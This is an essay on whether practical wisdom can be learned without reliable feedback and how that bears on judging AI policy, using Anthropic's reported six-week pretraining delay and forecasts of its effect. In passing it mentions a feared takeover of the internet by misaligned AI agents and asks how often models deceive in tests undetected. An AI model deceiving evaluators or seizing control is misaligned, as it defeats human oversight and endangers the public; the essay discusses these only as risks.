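Pointing to people who seem wise doesn't show that it is possible to become wise. Stock pickers also looked like experts until researchers checked their results, and nobody has a comparable way to check decisions about how to live. Wise teachers could supply the feedback, but a learner could find one only by luck or by already having the independent standard that Jacobson says is missing.

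Swartwood finds two problems with basing the standard on responses that all human beings share. On one interpretation, the Chinese philosopher Mengzi held that most people have the right basic feelings, such as compassion for a child about to fall into a well, and become virtuous by noticing and following them. The first problem is that people who share a basic feeling can extend it to new cases in different ways, and the feeling does not determine which extension is right. Compassion might lead one person to protect the friend at work and another to protect whoever the friend has harmed. The second is that the learner has to separate inborn feelings from those that came from family and culture, which also requires an independent standard.

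A more promising reply is that people can correct their judgments by making them consistent. Someone who reflects on why drunk driving is wrong may notice that it puts people at unnecessary risk, and then see that texting while driving does too. Swartwood calls such patterns in what makes conduct good or bad "content-based regularities". Gandhi reasoned this way when he tested a principle of nonviolence against a series of cases.

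Swartwood's example of a man named James shows why coherence isn't enough. As a young man, James feels torn when panhandlers ask him for money, because he sympathizes with them but also wants to spend the money on himself and his family. Over the years he comes to think that people in general are not self-reliant enough, perhaps because he works in the service industry, and the panhandlers' requests begin to seem less worthy of concern. He has learned no new facts about panhandlers and could not give an argument for the change. His views in old age are more coherent because the conflict is gone, but that doesn't make them more correct. If coherence were his only test, he would have to count the change as progress.

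Swartwood accepts Jacobson's point that, to become wise, people need feedback that they have some reason to trust apart from its agreement with what they already think about how to act. For example, a rule about when to empathize would not provide such feedback if a person had derived it from their existing views about how to treat others and trusted it only because it matched those views. Swartwood thinks it is enough if some people with a decent upbringing can become wise through feedback, because a bad upbringing may do damage that later reasoning can't entirely undo.

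### Feedback on how people decide

His own reply is that Jacobson has overlooked a second kind of pattern, procedural regularities, which are features of a way of deciding that tend to make its results good or bad. People can learn that the way they decided was bad, even if they have had no feedback that the decision itself was bad.

Swartwood gives several examples of such feedback. A person would stand by a good decision after learning what caused it. Someone who finds that they decided because of how another person framed the options, or because everyone around them expected it, has a reason to think again. A good decision also draws on concern for one's own welfare and other people's, so a person who notices that they can't imagine how others will be affected has found a fault in how they decide. Looking only for evidence that supports one's existing view is a similar fault. People can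 recognize these faults without first settling what to do about the friend or the panhandlers, which is why Swartwood thinks this feedback is independent in the way Jacobson demands.

The test only partly settles James's case. If he asks what changed his mind, he may find that it was years of serving demanding customers, few of whom were panhandlers. That should make him suspicious of the change. But a defender of the older James could say that service work taught him something true about people. Swartwood says that once we identify the features that make experiences enriching or corrupting, we can use them to evaluate changes like this one. However, identifying all of them seems to require some view about how much concern panhandlers deserve.

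Swartwood considers a more general version of this worry, which is that people's ideas about good reflection may be as parochial as their ideas about good conduct. Suppose a woman belongs to a culture that predicts the success of marriages from the stars and the flight of birds. Applying these methods more rigorously would not improve her predictions. But she might reflect on what she wants from a method and decide that it should yield specific predictions that hold up to repeated observation. She could then find methods that do better and revise her beliefs about particular couples. Swartwood concedes that she might instead keep her old methods, but that wouldn't show that nobody can learn to judge marriages better.

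This is a good answer to the claim that people can never get beyond the methods they grew up with. It doesn't fully answer Jacobson, because the woman's new standard for methods relies on comparing predictions with outcomes. Marriages last or fail, so she can count how often each method was right. A person who decides whether to report a friend gets no similar outcome to check the decision against. Swartwood says only that a "similar (though not identical)" process can lead to wisdom, and the missing outcomes are why it isn't identical. The same difference weakens his appeal to research in which experts improved most efficiently by getting feedback on how they decided, because in fields like firefighting, people can find out which ways of deciding work by seeing what happens to the fire.

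Swartwood also responds that all reasoning, including reasoning in science, starts from inherited standards. Nobody can set aside every standard at once, so people improve their understanding by testing some of their standards against others. Where a procedure is controversial, he suggests putting the burden of proof on one side. For example, when a decision affects the well-being of people very different from ourselves, we should need a good reason not to try to see it from their point of view.

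That is sensible advice, and reflection can expose some mistakes that consistency alone would leave in place, but it may not make anyone reliably better than other people at hard decisions. Swartwood says that feedback on procedures is not enough without feedback on the content of decisions, and the case of James shows how weak feedback on content can be. Premise 3 is that people can't get *sufficient* feedback. Swartwood has found more feedback than Jacobson allowed for, but he hasn't shown that it is sufficient.

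### Tsai's reply

Tsai also thinks the argument for what he calls the Feedback Objection is less sound than it appears. He questions whether every expert skill requires sufficient feedback and whether wisdom lacks it. The second question covers two complaints, that wisdom's goal is too broad or vague and that feedback about it is contentious.

If some expert skills don't need sufficient feedback, premise 2 is in doubt. An example from Kahneman, whom Swartwood quotes on a different point, seems to help Tsai, but it only moves the need for feedback from the individual to the group. A young platoon commander who has never seen combat will tense up when leading troops through a narrowing ravine, because instructors have taught him that such terrain favors an ambush. His intuition is useful even though he has had no feedback of his own, but the instructors' lesson presumably goes back to soldiers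 who walked into ambushes. A tradition of advice about how to live could give people useful intuitions in the same way, if the people who built it could tell good decisions from bad ones.

Tsai's argument about vagueness is stronger. The professionals studied in Klein's field often pursue vaguely defined goals, and some become experts anyway. Fire captains, for example, have no exact formula for weighing their goals against one another, but their colleagues can still tell who handles fires well.

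Disagreement about what counts as a bad result is a harder problem, and one that fire captains mostly don't face. Tsai's theory offers a partial solution. He holds that wisdom is a skill that promotes well-being, which he understands as "overall attitude success," meaning roughly that the things a person wants and aims at work out over their life as a whole. If he is right, a person's own satisfactions and regrets are better evidence than Jacobson allows, because succeeding by one's own standards is part of living well. The theory helps less when a decision mainly affects other people. Tsai considers a challenge to his view from evil achievements that are good for the person who achieves them, and someone who benefits this way may never receive any feedback that the achievement was wrong.

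### Which judgments about AI get feedback

Decisions about AI affect nearly everyone, so they are among the cases where personal satisfaction is a poor guide. But judging whether AI will go well involves many smaller judgments that differ greatly in how soon and how clearly people find out they were mistaken.

Predictions about next year's capabilities get the best feedback. Someone who predicts that within twelve months a model will be able to complete a certain kind of programming job will know by then whether they were right, and can make dozens of such predictions a year. This is close to the meteorologist's situation, with two differences. A model can pass a programming test and still be of limited use in a real company, so a person who practices on test scores mainly learns to predict test scores. The field also changes while people are learning about it. According to Hogarth and colleagues,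 a changing environment tends to be wicked unless people can infer the pattern of change from past experience, as they can with the seasons. People could learn a steady rate of improvement this way, but that would not prepare them for a sudden change in the rate.

The effect of a law takes longer to appear and is harder to interpret. Suppose a country requires AI companies to report serious incidents. Within a year or two, officials will know whether the companies are complying. But if the number of reports rises, that could be because there were more incidents or because companies started reporting ones they used to keep quiet about. Comparisons with other countries help, but nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the law. People who draft many laws can become skilled at writing rules that companies will follow, but they get much less practice at judging whether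 the rules made anyone safer.

Judgments about rare disasters are made in a wicked environment. If a warning leads companies to take precautions and no disaster follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. This is the reverse of the typhoid physician's problem, because the judge's action removes the evidence that the judgment was right. Someone who takes a serious risk and avoids disaster will also feel vindicated. And people can't learn from having been too optimistic about a disaster that nobody survives.

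Feedback on whether the whole transition to advanced AI went well will come last, if it comes at all. Kahneman and Klein classify long-term political forecasting, to a good approximation, as a zero-validity environment, one in which outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how. People can make good decisions without being able to predict the outcome, as poker players do, but poker players learn which bets are good over thousands of hands, and there will probably be only one transition to learn from.

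Using a statistical formula to make the judgment would not avoid the difficulty. Formulas often do better than experts in noisy environments because they detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. But to build one, people need a reliable measure of success and a set of similar past cases, and they have neither for the transition to advanced AI.

Even after a long wait, people might not be able to tell whether the transition went well, because they would judge it by values that it had helped to form. If they had gradually stopped caring about privacy, or about doing work that other people need, they might see no loss. They would be in the same position as James, whose new outlook approves of the change that produced it.

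These differences affect how far to trust a specialist. Kahneman and Klein observe that many professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell which are which. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced. Good feedback on short-term tasks then makes professionals confident about long-term ones too. An AI researcher who finds out every week whether an experiment worked risks being overconfident about the next thirty years, and so does an official with a good record of drafting regulations.

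Procedural feedback is available now and can fill part of the gap. An employee whose savings are in an AI company's shares can ask whether they would still consider the risks small if they worked elsewhere. A campaigner whose friends all expect catastrophe can ask whether they would still expect it if their friends did not. Groups can use Klein's premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down all the reasons why, and then read them out in turn, starting with the leader. A government could do this before adopting an AI policy, and would probably hear some objections that people had been keeping to themselves.

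None of this shows how likely a disaster is. The employee may find that their optimism has a suspicious origin and still be right. People could also test their methods on questions whose answers can be checked, as the woman in Swartwood's example did. If those who actively look for contrary evidence do better on one-year questions about AI, that is a reason to prefer their way of thinking on thirty-year questions too. The strength of that reason depends on how closely the long-term questions resemble the short-term ones, and the thirty-year answers that would show this are not yet available.

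There aren't even one-year questions on which to practice weighing aims. Suppose two people have each examined their own motives, looked for contrary evidence and run a premortem on the policy they prefer. Only one would accept a ten-year delay in new medicines to make a disaster somewhat less likely. Careful procedure may help them see that they agree about the probabilities and disagree about how much the delay matters. But if neither has made a procedural mistake, they can't tell from feedback on their procedure whose weights are right.

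## What judging whether AI goes well requires

Two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether a ten-year delay in new medicines is acceptable, and no machine-learning researcher can settle that for them. The case for treating judgments about AI as a matter for practical wisdom starts from disagreements of this sort. It has three premises:

1. "Well" is an evaluative word, so judging whether AI goes well means judging how good the outcome is as well as predicting it.
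2. The outcome could be better or worse in many respects, including safety, liberty, prosperity, fairness and the interests of later generations, and there is no common scale on which to add these up.
3. No single field supplies the weights.

The judgment about AI is therefore an all-things-considered one, of the kind that practical wisdom makes.

The first premise is hard to deny. Suppose someone correctly predicts that by 2050 AI will have doubled life expectancy, ended most paid work and given governments the means to read everyone's messages. People could accept the whole prediction and still disagree about whether AI had gone well.

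The second premise doesn't rule out comparisons. No unit measures both liberty and safety, but a law that banned all travel to prevent a few sprained ankles would clearly be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves the word "incomparable" for a more extreme case, in which no positive comparison between two options is true. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, considers incomparability the more important phenomenon. It is also the one that would be a problem here, because if a free but dangerous future and a safe but heavily policed one were incomparable, even a wise person would have no better answer to find. The premise doesn't imply relativism either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* points out, someone can believe in several basic values without thinking that all value systems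 are equally true.

Economics is the best candidate for a field that supplies weights. Economists can put safety, time and clean air on one scale by estimating what people would pay for them. But this counts a rich person's preferences more heavily than a poor person's unless someone decides to correct for it, and later generations can't pay anything. Economists usually deal with the future by using a discount rate, an annual percentage by which later gains and losses count for less. At 3 percent a year, a loss of 100 units a century from now counts as about 5 units today; at 1 percent it counts as about 37. The choice of rate depends partly on facts, such as how much richer people will be. It also depends on how much the interests of later generations should count, and economists have no special authority on that.

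The argument shows what sort of ability judging whether AI goes well requires, but not that anyone has it. The shortage of feedback on such decisions is a reason to doubt that anyone does.

### How different values combine

If there is no common scale, it is puzzling how anyone weighs such different things. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) proposes that the title phrase usually stands in for a more comprehensive value made up of the things considered. Suppose a hiring committee finds one philosopher more original and insightful and another clearer and more sensitive to history, but thinks the first is better all things considered. The committee is comparing the candidates' philosophical talent, and what that talent consists of explains how much originality counts against historical sensitivity. Chang thinks people do the same when the considerations have less in common, such as the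 cost, taste and healthfulness of a meal, although the comprehensive value often has no name.

Chang objects to the alternative view that values combine by themselves, as gravity and electromagnetism do without a third force to determine their joint effect. Chang argues that every force in the universe is in principle relevant to a physical explanation, whereas some values are irrelevant to a decision. For example, beauty is relevant when a fashion designer chooses between two models, even if they are twins and it makes no difference to the result, but not when a university chooses between two philosophers.

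Someone judging whether AI goes well has to decide which things matter and how much each matters relative to the others, and people can fail at either. Chang's example is a professor who treats discussions with a student purely as a source of intellectual enjoyment. It hasn't occurred to him that the student's needs matter, so he never weighs them at all.

"AI goes well" seems to name a comprehensive value, with safety, liberty and the rest as its parts, but it has to mean more than "being good overall" to help us weigh them. Chang warns that very general concepts, such as "value" or "what one has most reason to do", only group considerations together and give no way to rank them, just as the concept of color gives no way to rank red and blue. The further meaning could come from a picture of a society whose members are secure, govern themselves and can correct their mistakes. People have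 different pictures of AI going well, which is one reason they can agree that safety and liberty both matter and still weigh them differently.

Chang's theory is controversial, and *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticizes her defense of it. But the case for wisdom depends only on the claim that somebody has to judge what counts and how much, not on the whole theory.

Chang allows an exception for weights that people stipulate. She imagines deciding that the best evening is one part higher learning to two parts puerile humor. A ministry could likewise decree that safety counts for 60 percent of an AI policy's score and economic growth for 40 percent, and a clerk could then grade the policies. The ministry would still have needed good judgment to choose those weights and to leave out every other consideration.

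### Anthropic's six-week delay

In real decisions, these questions are mixed with technical ones. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). No incident prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is also moving more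 than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

Judging whether this was a good decision first requires some technical facts. Could a foreign intelligence service steal the weights now? How often does Anthropic's current model deceive people in tests, and how often do the tests miss it? How much of the security work can engineers finish in six weeks? People who work on security and model testing can answer these questions far better than a philosopher can.

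Judging whether AI goes well also requires forecasts. In September, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small presumably because researchers can keep making progress with the models they already have.

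Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this concession to have a larger effect, although it sounds smaller, if the company keeps it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how the wait would affect when superintelligence arrives. The table also gives estimates for the longer wait that Amodei wants legislators to require.

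| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
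| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimate of two to three days, even if right, doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have delayed. The delay's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and a hundred extra people could achieve some of that in six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, the company probably loses little of its lead, though society also gains little extra time.

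The rest of the judgment is weighing some harms against others. Any real delay means that some patients wait longer for treatments, which Amodei has personal reasons to take seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Not delaying risks great harm to people who had no part in the decision. One also has to compare an accident caused by haste with a future in which an authoritarian government has the most powerful AI, and knowing how to protect model weights doesn't help with that comparison.

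People often combine facts, forecasts and judgments of how much things matter in one sentence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it is possible to build it safely. His belief about safety is a technical forecast. His appeal to benefits combines a forecast about medicine and growth with a view about how much they matter. His remark about authoritarian states is mainly a judgment of how bad one outcome would be, but it also depends on the forecast that a pause would let them get ahead. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of that outcome might accept the whole sentence without noticing the forecasts in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that the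 right choices can make the risks very small.

That forecast accounts for much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. But he also cares who builds AI first, so if China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. If he came to expect a reliable method of aligning superintelligent AI within a year or two, his recommendations and Amodei's would probably become much more similar.

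To that extent, this dispute is a poor example for defenders of wisdom, because someone who knew how hard alignment will turn out to be could resolve a good part of it without being wise.

### Disagreement about what to consider

Other disagreements about AI are harder to reduce to forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast the technology improves. They recommend a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, with society's resilience at the center and alignment as only one part. They also want serious reform of the institutions through which people organize knowledge, work and government.

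Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and skeptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make drug testing faster. They accept that slowing technological change can give people valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and criticize, for example, resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

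Someone who agreed with them could still welcome Anthropic's delay, but would probably spend less time arguing about its length. They might ask instead whether hospitals could keep working through a cyberattack, or whether courts could cope with a flood of AI-written lawsuits. In Chang's terms, the disagreement is mostly about which things to consider. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its leaders' preoccupation with how capable the models become. Someone who has spent a career measuring capabilities is likely to consider them before other things.

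Facts matter to this disagreement too. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. If that gap closes soon, institutions may have less time to reform than the recommendations assume. But someone who knew it would close soon would still have to judge how much disruption to accept in exchange for faster drug trials.

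### Dividing the work between specialists and the public

Sorting a decision into parts suggests an objection to the whole argument. If probabilities and values can be separated so neatly, specialists could supply the probabilities and the public could supply the values, and nobody would need to be wise.

Suppose a delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 8 percent, and the public regards the disaster as a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss:

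- without the delay, 0.10 × 100 = 10 units
- with the delay, 0.08 × 100 = 8 units

The delay gains 2 units, so it is right if its drawbacks amount to 1 unit and wrong if they amount to 3. Specialists don't have to say how bad the disaster would be, and the public doesn't have to study machine learning.

Comparing a delay's harm with its gain is a useful way to find out what people disagree about. If one person thinks the delay does 1 unit of harm and another thinks it does 3, because they place different values on getting medicines earlier, more alignment research won't resolve their disagreement. If the public decided that the disaster was twice as bad, the gain from delaying would double from 2 units to 4, and the delay would be worthwhile even at 3 units of harm. But if the delay cut the probability of disaster only to 9.9 percent, the gain would be 0.1 units, and the delay would be a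 mistake even at 1 unit of harm.

The hard part is getting the 100, because someone has to combine deaths, lost freedoms and the prospects of people who do not exist yet into one number. A survey could measure how strongly people feel about each of these, but Chang argues that what people most strongly prefer is not the same as what is best. Someone would also have to decide how to combine different people's preferences. Most people have no settled view on such trade-offs until someone asks, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded.

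The calculation also assumes that only outcomes matter. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly and only about 60 percent when a rival does. That is correct if only the chance of things going right matters.

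In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Many people think George could be right to refuse, because he is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what someone else does. An engineer at an AI company may feel the same, and more accurate probabilities wouldn't show whether the engineer should act on that feeling.

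### Whether specialists can leave values out

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientific specialists cannot do their work without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

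Rudner asked how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also asked why they hadn't required more confidence, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all. One could ask an AI company the same questions when it concludes that a model is safe to release.

Rudner argued that scientists still make a value judgment when they report only a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. His reason was that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and so has to judge whether there is enough evidence for that hypothesis.

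Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments, but concluded from this that accepting or rejecting them is not the scientist's job. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with very different stakes. For example, being 95 percent sure that a certain model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon might be enough to let twenty vetted employees use it, but far too little to release it to a hundred million people. A scientist who accepts the claim has to choose one standard for both decisions. It is better to report the 95 percent and let each decision-maker judge whether that is enough.

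Jeffrey's position also suggests an answer to Rudner's last point. Having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a theory about one's confidence. A gambler can be willing to bet at certain odds without first proving that they are the right odds. This seems correct, so the division of labor still holds as an ideal.

Specialists often make value judgments when they describe the risks of AI. Lifland's estimates of the effect of a waiting period are medians of wide distributions, and someone mainly worried about the worst cases would want to see the extremes. Which figure to put in the summary depends partly on what one thinks readers should care about. Forecasters and executives also use terms that require a judgment, such as where "dangerous capabilities" begin. Amodei says that good choices can make the risks "very small" but gives no number in that passage. People might call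 a one-in-a-thousand risk very small for volunteers in a drug trial but find it intolerable if it applied to everyone alive.

Rudner proposed that scientists become precise about the value judgments they were making, since otherwise they would make them haphazardly. That would also help with AI. If specialists published full ranges of probabilities, defined their terms and listed the outcomes they had left out, the public would have much better information. Someone would still have to combine that information and notice when a forecaster had answered a slightly different question from the one that matters for the decision.

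None of this implies that the wisest person should decide. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow. Lifland expects many problems with a government power to block dangerous training and releases, but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. Amodei himself writes that society "must have a say." Citizens may have a right to decide about AI even if a wise adviser would decide better. The case for wisdom, if it succeeds, gives them a reason to want such an adviser.

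### From one person's life to a civilization's future

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that *practical wisdom* is the right name for what is missing. Most philosophical examples of wisdom are about decisions in private life, such as whether to confront a friend who has lied. Skill at such decisions may not help someone decide how fast a civilization should develop a technology.

Aristotle considered a version of this doubt in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He notes that people tend to apply the term "practical wisdom" to those who look after their own interests, and to think of politicians as busybodies. He replies that a person's own good perhaps can't exist without a household and a form of government. His model of practical wisdom, Pericles, was a statesman. Aristotle holds that political wisdom and practical wisdom are the same state of mind, though they differ in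 essence. The part that directs a city's affairs is legislative, and another part deals with particular decrees.

This shows that a standard account of practical wisdom includes public decisions, but not that people who are good at private decisions are also good at public ones. A parent knows the people whom a family decision affects, may favor their own child, and can see over the following weeks how everyone is coping. An official has to be fair to millions of strangers, many of whom have quite different ideas of a good life, and many good parents would do this badly. Since people who excel in other fields tend to do so only within their own domain, someone who wants to be wise about AI policy probably needs practice in public decisions as well as private ones.

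In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe the character traits people need to live well with emerging technologies, including humility, courage, care and perspective. She adapts the ancient idea of practical wisdom into what she calls "technomoral wisdom", which unites these traits so that a person can exercise each one intelligently and in the right circumstances. She thinks communities have to cultivate these traits together, since no individual controls how a technology develops.

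Vallor relies on character mainly because the effects of new technologies have become very hard to foresee. Rules for today's systems may fit next year's badly, so somebody must be able to see when a rule no longer serves its purpose. That is a good reason to want technomoral wisdom, but it doesn't show that people can acquire it, since the same unpredictability makes it harder to learn from experience.

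### Trained intuition without a precedent

Pericles's career shows how an experienced judge can go wrong in a new situation. At the start of the war with Sparta in 431 BC, he persuaded the Athenians to abandon the countryside, crowd inside the city's walls and rely on their fleet. The next year a plague broke out in the packed city and killed a large part of the population. Pericles had long experience of war, money and alliances, but none of an epidemic on this scale.

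According to the recognition-primed model, an expert usually acts well by recognizing a familiar kind of situation. Nobody has seen machines overtake people at most intellectual work, so nobody can recognize that situation as a whole. The intuitive ability is therefore the least useful here of the five in Swartwood's account of wisdom. A wise person could still deliberate and notice when a strong feeling of certainty was unfounded.

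Some parts of the situation are more familiar, because companies have promised to restrain themselves before and rivals have promised not to take advantage. A retired regulator might quickly sense which of Anthropic's commitments an outsider could verify and which would be easy to abandon. A diplomat might have a useful sense of how Chinese officials would interpret an American pause, although diplomats get few chances to test such judgments. These intuitions can be worth having even if nobody has a trained intuition about whether AI will go well overall.

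People also use metaphors to make up for the missing precedent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the second essay. Häggström thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Amodei also writes about a journey, but says its "most treacherous stretch" calls for slowing down enough to navigate it safely.

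Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog, where the intuition is to stop. That intuition is reliable for cars, since a parked car is out of danger whether or not other people keep driving. Amodei thinks AI is different because if his company stopped, others would continue and everyone would share the consequences. The metaphor can't settle this disagreement, because the intuition applies to AI only if Häggström is already right. A judge with good meta-cognitive ability would notice this, put the metaphor aside and ask what other companies and countries would do if Amodei's company stopped.

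### Three imagined judges

Suppose a parliamentary committee is considering a law that would force every leading AI company to delay its next pretraining run by six weeks. It asks three people for advice.

Helen chaired a hospital's ethics committee for twenty years and is about as wise as real people get, but she knows almost nothing about AI. She thinks carefully about patients waiting for new drugs, smaller companies, and people who will live with the results long after she is dead, and she recommends the law because it would give society time to prepare. She may weigh these interests extremely well. But if the AI Futures Project is roughly right, the law would give society only a few days, unless stopping every company at once had a much larger effect than stopping one. She passed over the 14-day wait because it is shorter than six weeks, though it would probably give society more time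 to prepare.

Marcus builds training systems and would never make that mistake. He advises the committee against the law because it would leave expensive computers idle and teach engineers nothing they couldn't learn while training. He hasn't considered that people outside the industry might want time to decide how to use these systems, or whether they want them at all. He is like Chang's professor, and the committee may not notice, because everything he tells them about pretraining is correct when they check it.

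Irene is a forecaster with excellent calibration, so about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen. She has also put all her money into Anthropic shares and cares about nothing else. The committee would be foolish to ignore her probabilities, but it has no reason to follow her recommendation. It might not realize what her aims are. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day that Amodei announced the delay. Irene might therefore recommend delays and pass for someone who worries about safety. She could also mislead the committee without giving a single bad probability, by forecasting only on questions whose answers suit her.

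The committee should go to Irene for an estimate, and check that she has answered all of its questions. For advice on what to do, Helen's shortcomings look the easiest of the three to fix. Marcus could explain pretraining to her in an afternoon, and she could read Irene's forecasts the same evening. Teaching Marcus to notice what he overlooks would take much longer, and Irene does not want to change. This difference is the best practical argument for preferring wisdom to domain knowledge in an adviser, but it depends on there being people like Helen, whose good judgment about hospital patients carries over to public policy.

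### How much a judge has to know

Helen's case might suggest that a wise judge needs to know only whom to ask, and nothing about AI itself. This is partly right. Nobody can master machine learning, economics and arms control, so everyone who judges whether AI will go well has to take most of the facts from other people. Patients with no medical training likewise often make sensible decisions about surgery.

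But asking good questions takes some knowledge too. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. In that case the "delay" might be part of the company's normal cycle and require it to give up almost nothing. Helen's experience of institutions might lead her to ask whether Anthropic would have done the same anyway. To understand the answer, or to notice an evasive one, she would need to know that developers train models in stages.

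She would have a similar problem with the forecasts. For the same 14-day wait, she would find estimated delays of two weeks, four weeks and 37 days. These estimates are consistent, because they refer to different milestones and the estimated delay grows as the milestones get more advanced. If she didn't know that, she might decide that the forecasters contradict one another and ignore them all.

A judge needs to know at least enough to ask the right questions, follow the answers and see which of them would change the decision. This is far less than it takes to build an AI system. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for a command of a field's language that lets someone talk fluently with its practitioners without being able to do their work. Helen probably needs less than that in AI, but she also needs some in several other fields. Even then,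 she may not know enough to tell which of two confident specialists is better.

She would also have to keep her knowledge up to date. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of such lessons, so he thinks extra time would now be valuable. If he is right, a wise person who studied the question thoroughly in 2023 but hasn't returned to it since could reason well from what she learned then and still give the wrong advice today.

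## The Berlin tests of wisdom-related knowledge

The committee could choose Helen as its adviser only if some people judge hard problems better than others, and if someone else can tell who they are. In the mid-1980s, psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began trying to measure an ability of this kind. Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues gave people a difficult problem from a fictional person's life, recorded what they said about it, and had trained raters score the transcripts.

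In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning knowledge and judgment about the human condition and about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. This includes knowing how people change as they age, what they owe one another, and how little anyone can know in advance. Tsai therefore counts the Berlin approach as a psychological version of the view that wisdom is a skill.

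Earlier research on expertise had mostly dealt with well-defined fields such as chess and physics, and the Berlin group acknowledged that wisdom is not one of them. They assumed that people could grade it anyway, and pointed out that raters agree closely after some training. But agreement among raters trained with the same manual shows only that they apply its definition consistently, and the definition could still be wrong.

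### From a life problem to a score

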